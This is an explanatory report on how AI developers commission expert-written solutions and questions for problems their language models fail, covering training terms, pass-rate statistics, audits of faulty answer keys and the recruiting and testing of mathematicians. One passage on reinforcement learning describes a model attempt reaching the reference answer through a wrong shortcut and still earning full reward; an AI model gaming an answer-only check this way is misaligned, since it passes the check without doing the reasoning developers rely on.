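# Expert-written answers to reasoning and mathematics questions that AI models get wrong

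## What expert-written answers are and where they are used

An expert answer is a trained specialist's answer to a question in their own field. AI developers pay mathematicians, scientists and other specialists for these answers, usually through data vendors, which are companies that recruit experts and sell their work. Developers most want answers to questions that their own models get wrong. These models are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Developers use the expert answers to train the models further and to test them.

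Surge AI, one such vendor, has published an example. Bogdan, an associate professor of mathematics at the University of Leicester, wrote a problem about the equation $x^3 + xy^2 - y^2z + nyz^2 = 0$. For each $n$ from 1 to 6, the solver finds the smallest positive whole number $z$ for which some positive whole numbers $x$ and $y$ satisfy the equation, then adds the six values, counting zero where no solution exists. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, got the total wrong. GPT-5 began with a brute-force search, tried a little algebra when the search looked too slow, and then relied on patterns in the solutions it had found.

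Bogdan then supplied the method, which is to turn the equation into an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic curve on which known points yield new ones), find a point that generates infinitely many others, translate those points back into solutions of the original equation, and keep the solution with the smallest $z$. GPT-5 followed these steps to the right answer, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed with the same help. GPT-5 seems to have been able to do the calculations once it had the method, while the other two needed more than the method.

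Surge AI does not report how many attempts each model had, or whether any developer trained on the problem. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) took problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, and kept the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, failed in all of 32 attempts. They then trained the model on material built from solutions to those problems that volunteers had written for a public wiki. Prolific, another vendor, describes a commercial example in which a client needed PhD-level mathematicians to write original problems with detailed solution paths for training a model's step-by-step reasoning.

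### The basic terms

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes, as an illustration, a school algebra problem simple enough to show what each term means. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the fraction equals 2/5, what is the numerator?

The **reference answer**, 14, is the final answer recorded as correct, without the steps used to reach it. The **worked solution** is the written steps that lead to 14 and justify it. If the numerator is $x$, the denominator is $3x - 7$ and $x/(3x - 7) = 2/5$. Cross-multiplying gives $5x = 6x - 14$, so $x = 14$, and 14/35 equals 2/5.

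A **reasoning trace** is the long text that a model produces while it works, including its false starts and checks. In a trace for this problem, the model might misread the denominator as $7 - 3x$, get 14/11, decide that this is an unlikely answer for a school exercise, and start again from the wording. People also make false starts and check their work, but they seldom show this to others. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), a study in which experienced competition solvers wrote out solutions to 50 problems, notes that people usually compose a solution after solving the problem informally. Mendes and colleagues add that experts leave out steps that a human reader can fill in but a model may not.

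In **supervised fine-tuning**, a model is trained further to reproduce example answers. The training program shows the model the fraction problem and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that each successive piece of the worked solution becomes more probable. This reinforces mistakes as well as correct steps. For example, the explanation that Surge AI published concludes from $x^3 = y(-xy + yz - nz^2)$ that $y$ is a multiple of $x^3$, when the equation shows that $x^3$ is a multiple of $y$. The mistake doesn't affect the final answer, because the elliptic-curve method doesn't depend on that line, but a model that learned to reproduce the text would learn a false step.

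**Reinforcement learning with checkable answers** needs only the final answer, 14. The model makes, say, eight attempts in its own words, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. An attempt that does not double the 7 ends with $5x = 6x - 7$ and the answer 7, and gets no reward. The program does not check the steps, so an attempt that multiplied the 2 in 2/5 by the 7 in the problem would also reach 14 and get the full reward. That shortcut gives the right answer only by accident. If the problem said "4 times" instead of "3 times", the shortcut would still give 14, but the correct numerator would be 14/3.

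If two of the eight attempts reach 14, the model's **pass rate** on the question is 25%. **Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Researchers estimate it from $n$ attempts, of which $c$ were correct, as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over the questions. With eight attempts and two successes, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

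An **unsolved question** is one that a model got wrong on every one of a stated number of attempts. The number matters because models solve more questions when given more attempts. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 64 attempts at each of a large set of American competition problems, and the share it solved rose from 57.3% at one attempt to 85.7% at 64. Every attempt at an unsolved question earns zero reward, so reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reinforce. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 823 of 5,584 training problems were unsolved after eight attempts each.

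### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

Job advertisements often combine different kinds of expert work. Mercor, another data vendor, advertises in *IMO Experts* for people who can write problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asks the same person to invent problems, evaluate AI-generated solutions and provide correct ones. Its *Mathematics PhD (Graduate or Candidate, Top 30 Program)* lists writing a problem with its reference answer separately from grading a model's proofs. Anyone budgeting a project has to separate these jobs because they give a developer different things.

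| Job | On the fraction problem | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer | The expert solves it and sets out the steps to 14 | The answer and a route to it |
| Judging a model's answer | The expert marks $5x = 6x - 7$ as the first wrong step | A verdict on text the model has already written |
| Ranking two answers | The expert prefers an attempt with one slip to a bare guess | An order, even when both attempts are wrong |
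| Inventing a new question | The expert writes a harder problem about fractions | A question, which still needs an answer |

Of these, only writing an answer dependably supplies knowledge the model lacks, and even that depends on the question. A model with a pass rate of 25% can already reach 14 and needs only a way to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. For a question the model hasn't solved, the expert's solution may be the only one available.

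People who judge answers work with what a model has already produced. Lightman and colleagues used human verdicts to train a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, and tested it by having it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The reward model could not pick a correct solution if none had been generated, however good the verdicts were. A verdict that locates the first error carries information, and producing it can take expertise. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematics, experts at the vendor Turing marked model solutions step by step, in a process that took over 500 hours. But they had official solutions as references, so they did not have to supply the missing mathematics themselves.

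*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, describes human annotators checking a model's answers but does not mention them writing solutions. When an earlier model, QwQ-32B, consistently failed to produce a correct solution to a question, annotators assessed the accuracy of its responses. This check can recover a correct answer that automatic marking had counted as wrong, but it does not supply a solution when the model has none.

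Ranking attempts gives even less information, because an expert can prefer one wrong attempt to another without revealing that the numerator is 14. Inventing a question exposes a weakness but doesn't fix it, so the person who writes the question usually writes the answer too. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) describes 607 problems by mathematics researchers and Olympiad medallists, each with a full solution by the same author. The team tried every candidate problem on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and rejected or revised those that did not make the models fail. Yet GPT-5, an older model, later got about 58% of its attempts at the finished set right. Many of these problems were evidently within reach of current models but hard to solve every time, so a model's failure on a problem doesn't show that it cannot solve it.

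### Three uses of the same answer

A developer can give a model the worked solution as an example to imitate, use the reference answer to mark attempts, or reserve the question and its answer for a test set.

Training models to imitate expert-written answers, seemingly the most direct use of them, has proved difficult. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), from ByteDance, UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, reports no benefit from fine-tuning directly on human solutions, because models often cannot imitate proofs so unlike their own reasoning. In the paper's alternative method, the model is shown part of the human solution and writes the reasoning itself.

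The expert's prose matters less in a marking key, but the question must have an answer that a program can compare. Cabrera and colleagues accepted only problems with a single whole number as the answer. Of the 5,409 problems that Yue and colleagues collected, 310 require a proof, so they have no final answer to match. A marking key can be small. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 3,995 questions, each with a means of checking the answer, for the stage of reinforcement learning devoted to reasoning. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

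If the answer key for the fraction problem wrongly listed 7, reinforcement learning would reward attempts that left out the doubling step, and a test would mark models wrong for solving the problem correctly.

A test item has the same parts as a training item, but its value depends on the model never having trained on it. Lightman and colleagues wanted more training material, so they moved 4,500 problems out of the test portion of MATH, a public collection of competition problems, leaving only 500 for testing. Publishing an item can also spoil it, because it may enter a model's training data without anyone choosing it. The HARP problems had been on a public wiki, with solutions, and Yue and colleagues noticed that Meta's Llama models did slightly better on the hardest group, often switching to the right answer with no justification. They suspected that the models had been trained on the problems.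 This risk is a large part of the case for paying experts to write new questions when competitions have already produced thousands. It also means a buyer should decide before delivery which items are for training and which are for testing.

### From school arithmetic to specialist questions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. It served all three uses, and its writers did not need specialist training. Freelancers from the hiring site Upwork wrote the first thousand problems, and Surge AI helped collect the rest. Contractors wrote both the problems and the solutions, sometimes starting from a question that GPT-3 had generated. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. A second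 check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues took as their estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

They fine-tuned models on the solutions to 7,500 of the problems and kept 1,000 for testing. They also used the final answers to label 100 attempts at each training problem right or wrong, then used these labels to train a "verifier" that chose among attempts. A model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) solved 20.6% of problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, compared with 5.2% after fine-tuning on final answers alone.

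Two years later OpenAI was paying people to judge solutions written by models. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model was trained on the labels only up to the first mistake. The team chose to show labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each contained at least one error the reward model had missed. The finished reward model, used to choose among many candidate solutions, selected one with a correct answer on 78.2% of the test problems.

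*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used people to supply questions rather than solutions when training its own models. Meta had too few difficult questions and too few correct step-by-step solutions to them. It drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills, identified those in which the model under-performed, and asked people for questions that exercised them. Llama 3 then produced several step-by-step solutions to each question. This method works on questions the model sometimes solves but helps little with those it never does.

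Such questions became scarce and sought after from 2025, as reasoning models spread. Developers train these models to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics biology and engineering* describes Scale AI, Toloka and Turing replacing low-cost workers with specialists who could devise complex tasks to train these models. Palazzolo, in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, reports that OpenAI asked scores of biology PhDs for a written summary of laboratory methods for measuring gene expression. A program cannot mark such a summary by comparing numbers.

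Developers also kept needing harder questions. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI began collecting new questions from mathematicians for a test set called FrontierMath, with tiers running from undergraduate to research level. By April 2025, according to Scientific American, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of them, and the project went on to a fourth tier meant to challenge academic mathematicians. One expert told The Information that he used to find three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 could not do. With GPT-5 he found one or two, so each usable question took him roughly twice as long.

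## Choosing which questions to send to experts

A team with a large pool of questions and a small budget for experts has to find the questions its model cannot answer. Usually the model makes $N$ attempts at each question, a program marks every attempt against the reference answer, and the team sorts the questions by pass rate. Questions that the model always gets right need no further work. Questions that it sometimes gets right suit reinforcement learning, and they need no expert solution because the model has already produced a correct one. Alibaba's team chose questions of this kind for Qwen3's reinforcement learning, requiring them to be as challenging as possible but still learnable for the model, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Questions with a pass rate at or near zero are the candidates for expert work.

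### What repeated failure proves

A pass rate based on a few attempts is a rough estimate. Suppose a model solves a question once in 32 attempts. With $n = 32$, $c = 1$ and $k = 8$, the pass@k estimator gives the chance that eight attempts would have included a success:

$$1 - \binom{31}{8} \Big/ \binom{32}{8} = 1 - \frac{24}{32} = 25\%$$

A team that stopped at eight attempts would therefore have had a 75% chance of recording this question as unsolved, and might have paid an expert for a solution the model could produce by itself.

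When no attempt succeeds, the estimator gives zero for every $k$ up to $n$, but the true pass rate may be higher. If it is $p$, then $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The highest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening is the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
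| 32 | 9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

Each of the 417 competition problems that Mendes and colleagues kept after 32 failures could still have a true pass rate of about 9%. In a large pool, some questions will go unsolved through bad luck. If 1,000 questions each have a true pass rate of 5%, about 194 will go unsolved in 32 attempts, and another 100 attempts at each of those would solve all but about one. Mendes and colleagues cite a possible cost of more than $1,000 per expert solution, so it makes sense to make a few hundred more attempts at each unsolved question first, if they cost less than that.

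The bound applies to one model with one set of settings. The same model can have a different pass rate when it is allowed to run code, search the web or write a longer reasoning trace, so the team should test it with the settings that will be used in practice.

### Finding failures without a reference answer

Many questions come without an answer, so the team needs indirect signs that the model got them wrong. One that is easy to collect is disagreement among the model's own attempts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this sign on trivia and science questions. They took a model's main answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then scored several methods for separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, a measure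 of disagreement scored 0.46 when the errors were self-consistent and 0.88 when they were not.

That drop is almost built into the method, since a model that gives the same answer every time shows no disagreement, whether it is right or wrong. The effect of model size is more worrying, because larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors could not be detected through disagreement.

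Low confidence is another sign that an answer is wrong. The team can check the probability the model assigned to its answer, or ask the model whether the answer is true and check the probability of "true". In the same test, the first measure's score fell from 0.82 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, and the second's fell from 0.76 to 0.63. Both measures still help somewhat, but they miss many wrong answers that the model is confident in.

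A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict, and that accurate models did so more than weak ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 9.6% is much lower partly because its denominator includes questions that Llama got right, while the 87% covers only models that were wrong.

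Shared errors like these make a majority vote less reliable, but they matter less when the team only wants to know which questions to check. The best model in the legal test was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, and all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. At least one other model therefore disagreed with the best model on more than four-fifths of its errors. But a team that flagged every disagreement would also send experts many questions that its best model had answered correctly.

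A team can also ask a model to judge the answers, but if the judge accepts a wrong answer, no expert sees the question. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 21 models as judges and found that the better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families, so the judge should come from a different developer. Judges also reject correct answers to hard questions, which wastes experts' time. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges tend to work out their own answer for comparison, and that this answer was wrong in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems.

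*Hard2Verify* reports that when three models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. This is only mildly encouraging, because a judge that simply approved every step would score as high as the share of steps written correctly.

All these methods miss questions that every model confidently answers in the same wrong way. To find such questions, the team has to send experts a random sample of the answers that raised no suspicion. The bound on repeated failures also applies here. If experts find no errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate among all the answers that raised no suspicion could still be as high as about 3%.

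### How two developers used people

For the first stage of Qwen3's reasoning training, Alibaba started with questions in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified reference answer or a set of code tests. It used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove questions that were hard to mark, such as those in several parts, and questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning step by step. After setting some questions aside for validation, Alibaba had QwQ-32B attempt each of the others $N$ times. *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not give the value of $N$.

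If at least one of QwQ-32B's attempts at a question was correct, the team filtered the responses, removing any that ended in a wrong answer, repeated themselves at length, relied on guesses, contradicted their own summary, mixed languages or looked too much like a validation item. If QwQ-32B consistently failed, human annotators assessed its responses. If they confirmed the failures, the question still had no correct response to train on.

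Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, instead had people work on questions that models had answered correctly. Its *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about images and video. To make training examples, Kuaishou had existing models write several solutions to each question, and a model judge checked both the final answer and the reasoning. The pipeline automatically discarded wrong answers and severely flawed reasoning. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, people corrected the reasoning. They also tightened some wordy solutions that were right in both respects.

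Kuaishou's reviewers therefore worked on questions that a model had already answered correctly. Repairing a nearly correct solution probably takes less time than writing a new one, but it doesn't help with questions where every attempt fails. Later, during reinforcement learning, the team returned to questions the model consistently failed and gave it graded hints. It used only questions with reliable reference answers, which was sensible because a model also fails every time when the reference answer is wrong.

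### Four causes of an apparent failure

Two audits show other reasons a pass rate can fall to zero. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older test sets by hand. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers examined apparent model errors on six physics test sets.

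| Cause | Example | What the question needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | The model treats the landing points of a projectile's fragments as if all the fragments landed at once | An expert solution | Ansari and colleagues |
| Ambiguous or contradictory question | A problem about cows starts with ten stalls and later mentions twenty | Rewriting or removal | Vendrow and colleagues |
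| Wrong reference answer | There are 14 bags of cookies, but the reference answer for the number of bags is 2 | A corrected reference answer | Vendrow and colleagues |
| Marking error | The program gives no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer is written $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal to it | Better marking | Ansari and colleagues |

Only hard questions call for an expert solution, and they can be a small minority of the questions a model appears to fail. In four of the six physics sets, the auditors looked only at questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had originally been marked wrong, which are the questions the usual procedure would send to experts. Of 250 such cases, 143 had a faulty question or reference answer, 95 were marking errors, and 12 were real mistakes by the model. Most of the marking errors came from two sets with rigid marking programs,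 so a team with better marking would see fewer. Even without marking errors, only 12 of the remaining 155 cases would be real mistakes by the model.

Some real failures don't need an expert solution either. One physics question asked for the sum of three numbers called symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. An expert's derivation would add little to what the model had already worked out.

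The older test sets also had flawed questions and reference answers, which caused more than half of the apparent model errors on most of them. The share was 77% for SVAMP, a set of school word problems, and 48% for GSM8K. In the six mathematics sets, Vendrow and colleagues removed 76 badly written questions but corrected only seven reference answers. They inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong. This method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key, for example because an ambiguous sentence was interpreted as its writer intended.

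The wrong answers can help to separate the causes. Vendrow and colleagues expected models to disagree with a wrong reference answer, and to disagree with one another when a question was badly written. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the answer key marked as wrong. In six of these, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous disagreement with the key is therefore a good reason to check it, but not proof of an error, because models also make the same mistakes, as the Colombian law test showed. In most cases where all 37 models failed, the key was right.

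A small project can do this check by hand. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 73 multiple-choice statistics questions to 15 models and reviewed each question that no more than one model got right. They found two wrong answer keys. The other questions were hard, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not been shown. An expert could not have answered a question of this last kind on its own either.

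Marking errors are the easiest to remove, since a person or a model can compare two forms of an answer without solving the problem. But model judges can also introduce errors. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in different reference answers and found that judges often did not follow the one supplied when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. A judge that makes the same error as the model under test could mark a wrong answer correct, and the question would never reach an expert.

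### Why better models leave a worse set of failures

As a model improves, it solves more of the sound questions, but the faulty ones remain among those it is marked wrong on. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 questions are sound and the other 50 have wrong reference answers, which the model never matches.

| Sound questions solved | Real failures | Wrong reference answers | Wrong references as a share of all failures |
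|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

If a team paid for solutions to all 69 of the strongest model's apparent failures, 19 would address a real weakness. At $1,000 a solution, each useful one would cost about $3,600. To bring wrong references back down to 10% of the failures, the team would have to cut them from 50 per 1,000 questions to about two.

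Giving a model more attempts, like using a better model, removes sound questions from the list of failures, as it should. But no number of attempts will produce a match with a wrong reference answer, so a question still unsolved after 512 attempts is more likely to be faulty than one unsolved after eight.

The calculation leaves out ambiguous questions and marking errors, which would make the result worse. On the other hand, a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key, either because it makes the same mistake as the key's author or because the key was in its training data. In either case, an expert should first check whether the question has a single answer and whether the key is right, and should write a full solution only if the failure is real.

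### Collecting old questions or paying for new ones

Existing questions are easy to collect, and many come with solutions. Mendes and colleagues took their 417 problems from competitions held between 1985 and 2023 and, with permission, collected another 669 proof problems and their solutions from an Olympiad coach's website. The problems' writers had human contestants in mind, so they had no reason to target a model's weaknesses.

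But strong models can solve most existing questions, so few are left to collect. Three of the physics sets that Ansari and colleagues audited came from existing exercises and examinations. After the auditors excluded faulty questions and corrected the marking, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% to 96% of the remaining questions at least once in four attempts. The source material was public, so the model may have remembered some of the answers.

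The alternative is to pay experts for new questions that a current model gets wrong. The expert drafts a question, tries it on the model, and submits it if the model fails. Cabrera and colleagues enforced such a rule for their 607 mathematics problems. The rule creates the same selection effect as before, even if every writer is honest. If 5% of the drafts have wrong reference answers and the model solves 90% of the sound drafts, about a third of the submitted questions will have wrong reference answers.

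The number of attempts also matters. If the model gets only one attempt, a question it solves 80% of the time has a one in five chance of being accepted, so a writer with ten such questions can expect two to be accepted. If the model has to fail four times out of four, the chance for each question drops to 0.16%.

Payment that depends on the model failing also rewards the wrong kind of difficulty, because leaving out a convention or hiding an exception may be quicker than finding a problem that needs deep knowledge. When a question leaves out a convention, a correct answer may not match the key. One audited physics question called for an energy without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two gave results that differed by a factor of four. The auditor fixed the question by adding the missing formula.

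A trick question does have one correct answer. Another physics problem allowed the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero, which would rule out superconductivity. GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked this case in all four attempts. The writer may not have intended a trap, and the model's error was real, but the solution mostly teaches a model to check special cases. A buyer who wants harder physics should ask the writer to explain which step is difficult and why.

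Expert-written questions had more faults in the physics audit. The auditors excluded 86 of the 202 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large expert-written test, compared with 13 to 26 out of 100 in each of the three sets drawn from existing material. Incentives may not explain the difference, because the expert-written questions were also harder and more specialised, and the auditors examined only those that the model had failed. A buyer can still make vagueness less profitable by paying a basic fee for any sound question, and a bonus for a wrong model answer only after a second expert has reached the writer's answer from the question alone.

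## Recruiting experts and testing their competence

Anyone who checks a question that AI models got wrong has to know the field well enough to tell a hard problem from a faulty answer key. Hiring such a person usually takes six steps, each of which catches problems the others miss.

| Step | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Define the sub-field | Questions that the planned recruits could not answer | Whether a particular candidate is any good |
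| Find candidates | Too few specialists at the price offered | Competence |
| Check identity and credentials | Impostors and false degrees | Forgotten knowledge, or a stranger doing the work later |
| Interview | Shallow knowledge, invented experience, poor explanations | Ability to solve a problem that takes hours |
| Work-sample test | Weak solvers and unclear writers | Luck, outside help, or carelessness that starts after hiring |
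| Probation on questions with known answers | Falling effort, or a poor match with the real questions | Errors on topics that the known questions leave out |

A degree in mathematics is too broad a requirement for most projects. Bogdan's cubic equation requires someone who knows elliptic curves well, and a statistician with an equally good doctorate might need days to learn the method. Mercor's advertisement for an *Applied Mathematics Benchmark Specialist* covers six domains, from signal processing to climate modelling, though few people could write postgraduate questions in more than one or two. A team can ask one trusted mathematician to sort 50 of its unsolved questions by topic, then recruit specialists in the same proportions.

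Vendors find candidates through standing pools and referrals. Mercor's *Mathematics Expert* is a permanent listing that isn't tied to a particular job. Anyone who refers a mathematician earns 20% of that person's pay, capped at four times the hourly rate of the mathematician's first role, or $300 for someone on $75 an hour. Referrals are a cheap way to recruit in a small field, but they tend to bring in people from the same department, who may have learned the same habits and make the same mistakes. Handshake, a careers platform for students that entered this market in 2025, draws on 18 million students and alumni, according to *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a profile written for investors.

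Mercor runs its formal checks after a project has selected someone. Kim lists an identity check through the company Persona and a background check through providers such as Certn. These checks establish who the person is and perhaps that a degree is real, but a doctorate only shows that its holder once knew one narrow topic well. A recruiter learns more by comparing the thesis title with the project's sub-field. Olympiad results are public, so a recruiter can confirm a claimed medal in minutes.

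Software often conducts the interview. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's voice agent reads the candidate's CV and asks questions for about 20 minutes, and that staff then review the interview. This can identify candidates who cannot discuss their own thesis, but it doesn't test whether they would finish a problem that takes an afternoon, and it probably favours fluent speakers. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and a pass carries over to other compatible roles. This saves specialists from repeating the interview, but someone who did well on algebra could then join a probability project with no further check. Buyers should ask the vendor how interview scores compare with the share of each person's work that reviewers later accepted, and should set their own test whatever the answer.

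### How long the test should be

Suppose a candidate solves each test question with probability $p$, independently of the others. On a test of $n$ questions with a pass mark of $m$, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

On a 10-question test with a pass mark of 9, a candidate who solves 90% of such questions passes 74% of the time, and one who solves 70% passes 15% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 17, the stronger candidate is more likely to pass and the weaker one is less likely to.

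The number of weak solvers who pass also depends on who applies. The last column below assumes that 20 of every 100 applicants are 90% solvers and the other 80 are 70% solvers.

| Test | 90% solver passes | 70% solver passes | Weak solvers among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, pass mark 9 | 74% | 15% | 45% |
| 20 questions, pass mark 17 | 87% | 11% | 33% |
| 20 questions, pass mark 17, then 20 more in probation with the same mark | 75% | 1% | 6% |

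Even with the longer test, one in three people who pass is a weak solver, because many more weak solvers than strong ones applied. Probation removes most of them. During the first weeks of paid work, the team mixes in unmarked questions whose answers it has already confirmed, and ends the contract of anyone who scores below the pass mark on them. This also removes about 13% of the strong solvers who passed the first test. A team short of strong solvers could lower the probation pass mark to 16. Then 83% of strong applicants would pass both stages, instead of 75%, along with about 3% of weak applicants.

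Retakes make the test much less selective. If candidates can take the 20-question test three times, with fresh questions each time, the chance that someone who solves 70% of such questions passes at least once rises from 11% to 29%.

Wrong answer keys do even more harm, and they harm the best candidates. If two of the 20 keys are wrong, a candidate must answer 17 of the 18 sound questions correctly to pass, and someone who solves 90% of such questions will do that only 45% of the time. The audits in the previous section found faults at about this rate or higher in several published test sets, so a team shouldn't build its test from these sets without checking each item by hand.

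The formula's weakest assumption is that a candidate's answers to different questions are independent. Candidates tend to fail whole topics, so a team learns little more from 20 questions on one topic than from five. The questions should cover the sub-field's topics in roughly the proportions in which they come up in the real work.

A long test is also expensive. At half an hour per question, 20 questions take ten hours. At $75 an hour, testing 100 people would cost $75,000 and find about 17 strong solvers, or some $4,300 for each. The best argument for a cheap interview before the test, even an imprecise one, is that if it removed half of the weak applicants and none of the strong ones, the testing cost per strong solver would fall to about $2,600.

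Candidates who take a test at home can also ask a model for the answers, and the best models now solve most textbook problems. A team that collects its model's failures can include a few questions that the model gets wrong and whose answers the team has confirmed. Each question may leak once it is used, so the team should use them sparingly and follow up with a live conversation in which the candidate explains a step of their solution.

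A test that marks only final answers doesn't show whether someone can write a worked solution. According to Mercor's *Mathematics Expert* listing, where people trained matters less than whether they can tell a proof from "a convincing sketch" and say where the gap is. A team can test this by giving candidates several short proofs, some sound and some with one hidden error, and asking for the first false step, if any. Without the sound proofs, a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.

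### GPQA: measuring the gap between experts and outsiders

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) used the classic design for showing that questions need real expertise. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The team hired 61 contractors through Upwork who held a PhD in their field or were studying for one. One expert wrote each question and explained the answer. A second expert in the same field answered it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the revised version. Three skilled non-experts then tried to answer it.

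The non-experts were contractors from the same pool working outside their own field, so a physicist might face a question in organic chemistry. Comparing chemists with the general public instead would have mixed the effect of knowing chemistry with those of general ability, patience and practice at hard exams. The non-experts could use anything on the web except AI assistants. They had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question and spent more than 30 on average.

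Everyone received a base fee for each question plus bonuses, averaging about $95 an hour in total. Writers earned a bonus for each expert who chose their answer and another for each non-expert who did not. Those who answered earned a bonus for being right, which gave the non-experts a reason to keep searching. Writers lost the non-expert bonus if a question was easy and risked losing the expert bonus if it was vague. They therefore had no incentive to leave out a convention, which writers can have when they only need to make a model fail.

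Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. Non-experts answered 34% correctly. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so if people guessed whenever they did not know, the experts knew the answer to about 53% of the questions and the non-experts to about 12%. This correction widens the gap between the two groups, but it is rough because people can often rule out an option or two.

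The experts' 65% score also suggests that a strict recruitment test can exclude qualified people. These experts had or were close to finishing a doctorate in the right subject and stood to earn a bonus, yet they disagreed with the writer on about a third of the questions. Some of those questions were probably faulty, and others fell outside the expert's specialty. A pass mark of 17 out of 20 on similar questions would have turned away most of the participants.

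GPQA Diamond, the best-known part of the set, contains 198 questions, broadly those that both experts answered in agreement with the writer and most non-experts got wrong. The original experts' scores on Diamond are inflated because their correct answers helped select the questions. The best system built on GPT-4 reached 39% in 2023, but in September 2024 OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that its o1 model had outscored PhD-level experts on Diamond.

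A recruiter can use a small version of this design by giving a draft test to three specialists of known ability and to three clever people from a neighbouring field who have web access. If the outsiders pass, the test measures skill at searching. The recruiter should now also try the test on a current model, because a test that the model passes will not screen out candidates who use one.

### What vendors ask for and what they pay

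The large vendors built their pools for different purposes, and the size of a pool is a poor guide to how many mathematicians are in it. Turing began by placing software developers and has more than three million of them registered, according to Kim. Surge AI has about a million annotators. Scale AI began in data labelling and runs Outlier, a platform for freelancers. Mercor and Micro1 started as recruiters that used AI to interview candidates.

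Mercor's public listings give the clearest view of what mathematicians earn.

| Mercor listing | Background asked for | Advertised rate | How pay works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Expert | Graduate degree, or equivalent research or competition record | $40–75 an hour on most past contracts | Set by each project |
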